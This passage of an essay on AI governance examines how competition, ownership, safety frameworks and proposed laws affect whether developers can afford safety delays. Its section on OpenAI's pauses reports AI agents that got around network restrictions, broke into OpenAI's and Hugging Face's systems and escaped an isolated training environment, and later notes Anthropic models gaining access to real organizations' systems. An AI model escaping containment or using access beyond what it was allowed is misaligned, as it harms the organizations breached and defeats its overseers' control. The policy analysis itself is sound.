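A single public developer would end the commercial race within its own country, because it would have no domestic rival to lose customers to if it waited three months. The race between countries is harder to stop. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept nuclear weapons under US government control, so American companies did not race each other to build them. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the two countries went on to stockpile more than 70,000 nuclear weapons. Rocky Flats contaminated its neighbours' soil while making triggers for the US weapons in that race.

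Intelsat had an easier time because its likely rivals were weak or uninterested. European governments considered building their own system, realized they lacked the technology, and joined Intelsat. The Soviet Union had little use for an international network, since most of its long-distance calls were domestic. It started a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

China's position in AI is more like the Soviet position on the bomb. It has capable developers and strong military reasons not to depend on an American project. It would probably race harder against a US national project than against companies whose shares it could buy, as Bostrom argues, especially if the project's stated purpose were to reach AGI before China.

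MacAskill's ban on outside training would end the race if it covered China. Allies might be able to enforce part of it by withholding the most advanced chips, which depend on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Forethought considers both companies irreplaceable for now, but withholding chips would also give China a strong reason to learn to make its own. Forethought accepts that including China could reduce both racing and the risk of war, but still expects a small group of allies to be easier to organize and to trust with secrets. Whenever someone proposed a delay, the members of an allies-only project would have to weigh the danger of an accident against losing three months of their lead over China. Generals and ministers may be less willing to give up that lead than shareholders are to give up $500 million.

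## Whether competition leaves any owner free to pay for safety

Some people who work on AI policy think the race between companies for customers, staff and computers already makes ownership irrelevant, even apart from the race between governments for military advantage. They argue that a frontier developer needs more money and computing power for each new model, and that only large investors and technology companies can supply them. Those suppliers have to justify enormous spending to their own shareholders, so they won't buy machines for a developer that might shelve a finished model for the public's sake when a less scrupulous developer would put the machines to use. On this view, a developer that gives up profit loses its suppliers and falls behind the leading developers, whatever its charter provides.

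On this view, a trust or nonprofit survives only because it hasn't yet got in the way of profit. Once it does, the computers and researchers can move elsewhere and leave an empty legal shell, as nearly happened to OpenAI in November 2023. Proponents of this view usually advise focusing less on company structures and more on legislation.

Like Hansmann's rule, the argument assumes that competition drives out firms with extra costs, but it does not specify how quickly. A developer only has to earn enough to keep its suppliers, and its owners can spend anything beyond that on safety.

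### Drift without shareholders

Oliver Hart, whose model of public ownership appeared earlier, and the economist Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the process by which a well-meaning company can lose its good intentions. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price for a clean company that it plans to run in a dirty way. Someone with 1,000 shares gains $10,000 by selling. She might give up $50,000 to prevent the damage, but if her decision has a one-in-a-million chance of settling the outcome, refusing is worth only 5 cents to her, so she sells, as do the other shareholders. Directors who foresee this adopt the dirty plan themselves to keep the bidder away.

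Hart and Zingales suggest that companies can resist by giving control to a founder or to a board like a charity's, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computers. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any shareholder, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Unlike the salaried bank manager in the earlier example, an engineer with millions of dollars in stock gains a great deal if a gamble succeeds and can easily find other work if it fails.

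One remedy in the chapter is to tie how many shares employees receive to safety results, usually over three years. This requires measuring safety, and the worst dangers may take longer than three years to appear. Another remedy is to pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that the company doesn't have to repay if it keeps its social promises. Few people would buy such bonds in the quantities a frontier developer needs. If a company borrowed $10 billion at 3 per cent interest when lenders normally charged 6, its lenders would give up $300 million a year.

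### Who can leave, and how fast

Public shareholders can sell in seconds, but the company keeps what they paid for new shares. Customers can leave almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's revenue to charges for the amount of data its models process, rather than to subscriptions. A business that pays by use can send next week's work to another model. But a delayed release doesn't make the existing model worse, so customers have a reason to leave only when a rival offers something better.

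Employees can change jobs within weeks, though a mass departure requires another employer with enough spare computing power, as Microsoft had in 2023. Computing suppliers are the slowest to leave, because long contracts bind both sides. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A supplier that dislikes a safety delay generally has to keep providing computing power as long as Anthropic pays. If Anthropic stopped paying, the supplier could probably find another customer quickly while computing power is scarce.

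Developers also differ in how much new money they need. Google DeepMind can draw on Alphabet's advertising profits. Anthropic had about $200 billion after its share sale, including the cash it already held. OpenAI is more exposed, since it failed to find enough buyers for a $30 billion funding round this autumn. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that investors are growing nervous about the sums going into AI. If that continues, it will first affect developers that have to raise money soon, and the argument that only profit-seekers survive fits them best.

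### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned run on hold, and in mid-August a significant number of other projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Its new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power the monitored models use. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert, they are supposed to pause the activity.

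A second pause followed in September, after an agent escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was training it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure.

OpenAI still released Astra that month, and there was no sign that its computing suppliers were leaving. A developer can evidently stop important work for a few weeks and remain at the frontier. The pauses are weaker evidence of a costly safety commitment, because the models had broken into OpenAI's own systems and almost any owner would have wanted to fix the problem. OpenAI doesn't mention the Foundation or its safety committee in its August account, so we can also learn little about nonprofit control from the pauses.

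### The price of waiting three months

The earlier example put the cost of a three-month delay at $500 million for a developer worth $20 billion. The leading companies are now far larger. A hypothetical developer might have revenue of $17 billion a quarter, about the same as Anthropic's, and a two-month lead over its rivals. It stops training and the release of a new model for three months. The new model would have added $5 billion of revenue a quarter, of which the developer would have kept 60% after paying to run its models.

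If rivals carry on, customers worth $2 billion leave during the delay, and for a year afterwards the developer does $3 billion less business each quarter than it otherwise would have. If rivals also wait, customers have no better developer to switch to.

| | Rivals carry on | Rivals also wait |
|---|---|---|
| New sales put off for a quarter | 5 | 5 |
| Customers who leave during the delay | 2 | 0 |
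| Business lost over the next year | 12 | 0 |
| Total revenue lost | 19 | 5 |
| Profit lost | 11.4 | 3 |
| Place in the race afterwards | One month behind | Two months ahead |

Anthropic could afford the larger loss, which is less than 1 per cent of the company's value at listing and about 6 per cent of the cash it had after the share sale. After giving away 80 per cent of their equity, its seven founders would bear about $200 million of the loss between them. One such delay would probably not drive a rich developer from the frontier, so its owners can choose to pay for it.

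Repeated delays would be harder to survive. A second delay on the same terms would leave the developer four months behind. A single delay would do the same if the rivals' new models doubled the speed of their research, because the rivals would then make six months' progress in three. A developer could keep its lead by using the model for its own research while withholding it from customers, but that would protect the public less, because models can also do damage during internal work, as OpenAI's agents did.

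If the rivals have similar costs, they gain the $8.4 billion of profit on the business that moves to them, so most of the larger loss isn't a loss to society. Competition makes a delay nearly four times as expensive for the developer that waits alone. The delay also achieves less, because a criminal can turn to a rival's model for help.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers address this problem in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In its looser framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the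 protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect because it reserved its highest risk categories for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model might therefore fall outside them if a rival's model could already do the same harm. Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, a footnote allowed for the possibility that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival had reached the same level of danger without them.

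Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 8, 6 and 3 out of ten, and each may cut its own to just above the weakest rival's. The first two can fall to 4, but nothing requires the third to improve.

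A promise that depends on rivals can also raise standards, as in "we will wait three months if the other two do". In the example, this costs a developer $3 billion if the others agree and nothing if they refuse. Some treaties work this way, including the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer and took effect only after at least eleven countries responsible for two-thirds of consumption had ratified it.

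Such promises work only if some owners want the delay. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody raced. Whether the comparison fits depends on what the owners want. The table shows one developer's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with everybody racing. It assumes that releasing a model while the others wait brings in an extra $6 billion of profit, and that a delay prevents harm only if everyone joins.

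| | Owner who wants only profit | Owner who values the safety gain at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits | −3 | 2 |
| Everyone races | 0 | 0 |
| This developer waits alone | −11.4 | −11.4 |
| This developer races while others wait | 6 | 6 |

Racing suits the first owner best in every case, so it has no reason to want an agreement. The second would gain from an agreement but would be tempted to cheat. That temptation shrinks if the others can see the cheating and respond at once, because the cheater then gains a few days' sales instead of a quarter's. A training run is harder to see than a release, so an agreement to pause training needs something outsiders can measure.

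### Limits that every developer would share

Support for slowing down together grew quickly in 2026. In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies called for a slower pace, Constantin reports. In September, Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the improvement of its most capable models, and he promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Altman promised the same. Musk and Hassabis expressed support, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that month, called for common measurements and shared incident reporting, with the United States in the lead.

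In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measurement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Early in training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it gives probability *p* to the piece that actually follows, its loss *L* is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample, and its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

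A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer view of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing them despite that disadvantage.

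On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present the limits as a way to keep humanity in control of its future. Developers could raise a limit as safety methods improved, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing it. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Without those details, the proposal doesn't yet require anything of any owner.

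Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details. First, loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Third, a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

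Kaplan also wants developers to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are sensible additions, although Anthropic, like any developer, has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. The owner's motives matter again because a developer could game the score. An owner who wanted only profit would look for ways around the limit, and its competitors might not notice for months.

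Competition law is another obstacle. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that developers could break antitrust law by sharing safety research directly, and that a government or private body may have to act as intermediary. Rivals who agreed to hold back products would run a greater risk, because cartels also restrict supply to raise prices. Under Pachocki's idea, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt the common limits individually. That may be easier to defend in court, but nobody would enforce the limits.

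### What the Accord and the bills would require

A government can impose the same cost on every developer, so they don't have to trust each other. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, goes only a small way towards this. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and hiring auditors costs little compared with delaying a model.

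Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would add | Effect on a developer that wants to wait |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Rivals could still compete by taking fewer precautions, unless the government blocked their models |
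| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A careless rival could not release first simply by skipping the tests |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and power to limit how fast abilities grow | Rivals would face similar limits and pay for more of the harm they cause |

Requiring approval before release might work better than a joint delay, which sets all three developers back the same three months however careful they have been. If approval is required, the first developer to finish its safety work can sell first, so even an owner interested only in profit has a reason to do that work quickly. But no American law would bind DeepSeek's training in China, and American developers could still argue that they were falling behind.

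Ball instead proposes letting developers choose oversight by government-authorized private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This could attract owners who would otherwise resist oversight. But it would also reduce the liability that gives them a financial reason to prevent misuse, so the public would depend heavily on how strict the private bodies were.

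Existing law does little to equalize costs. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter takes in that much in about eight minutes. The law may also encourage vague commitments, because a developer that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise.

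### Why rules still need willing owners

A regulator has to learn about a danger before it can act. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found four cases in which its models had gained access to real organizations' systems. Outsiders could hardly have searched those records without Anthropic's cooperation. Evaluators based inside companies would reduce this dependence, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, but they would still depend on managers not hiding things.

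Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to start by publishing who can stop a model, who answers for approving it, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop it, with contracts and laws to come later. They examined fifty older safeguards, from football referees to stock-market trading halts, and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Their selection favours rules that lasted, since people seldom remember the ones that nobody copied. Almost any owner could also afford to publish names and procedures, so doing so is little evidence that an owner would accept an $11.4 billion loss.

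Owners also influence whether the rules pass. In 2024 California's legislature approved a bill, SB 1047, that would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Legal form doesn't explain those positions well. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit and took the same side as Google and Meta, while Musk, whose company had just dropped its benefit status, took the other. His support may have been sincere, but rules that slow everyone down also help a company that is trying to catch up. OpenAI's new duty on safety doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, so its directors could hold back a dangerous model at great expense and still let the company lobby against a law that would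 make its rivals do the same.
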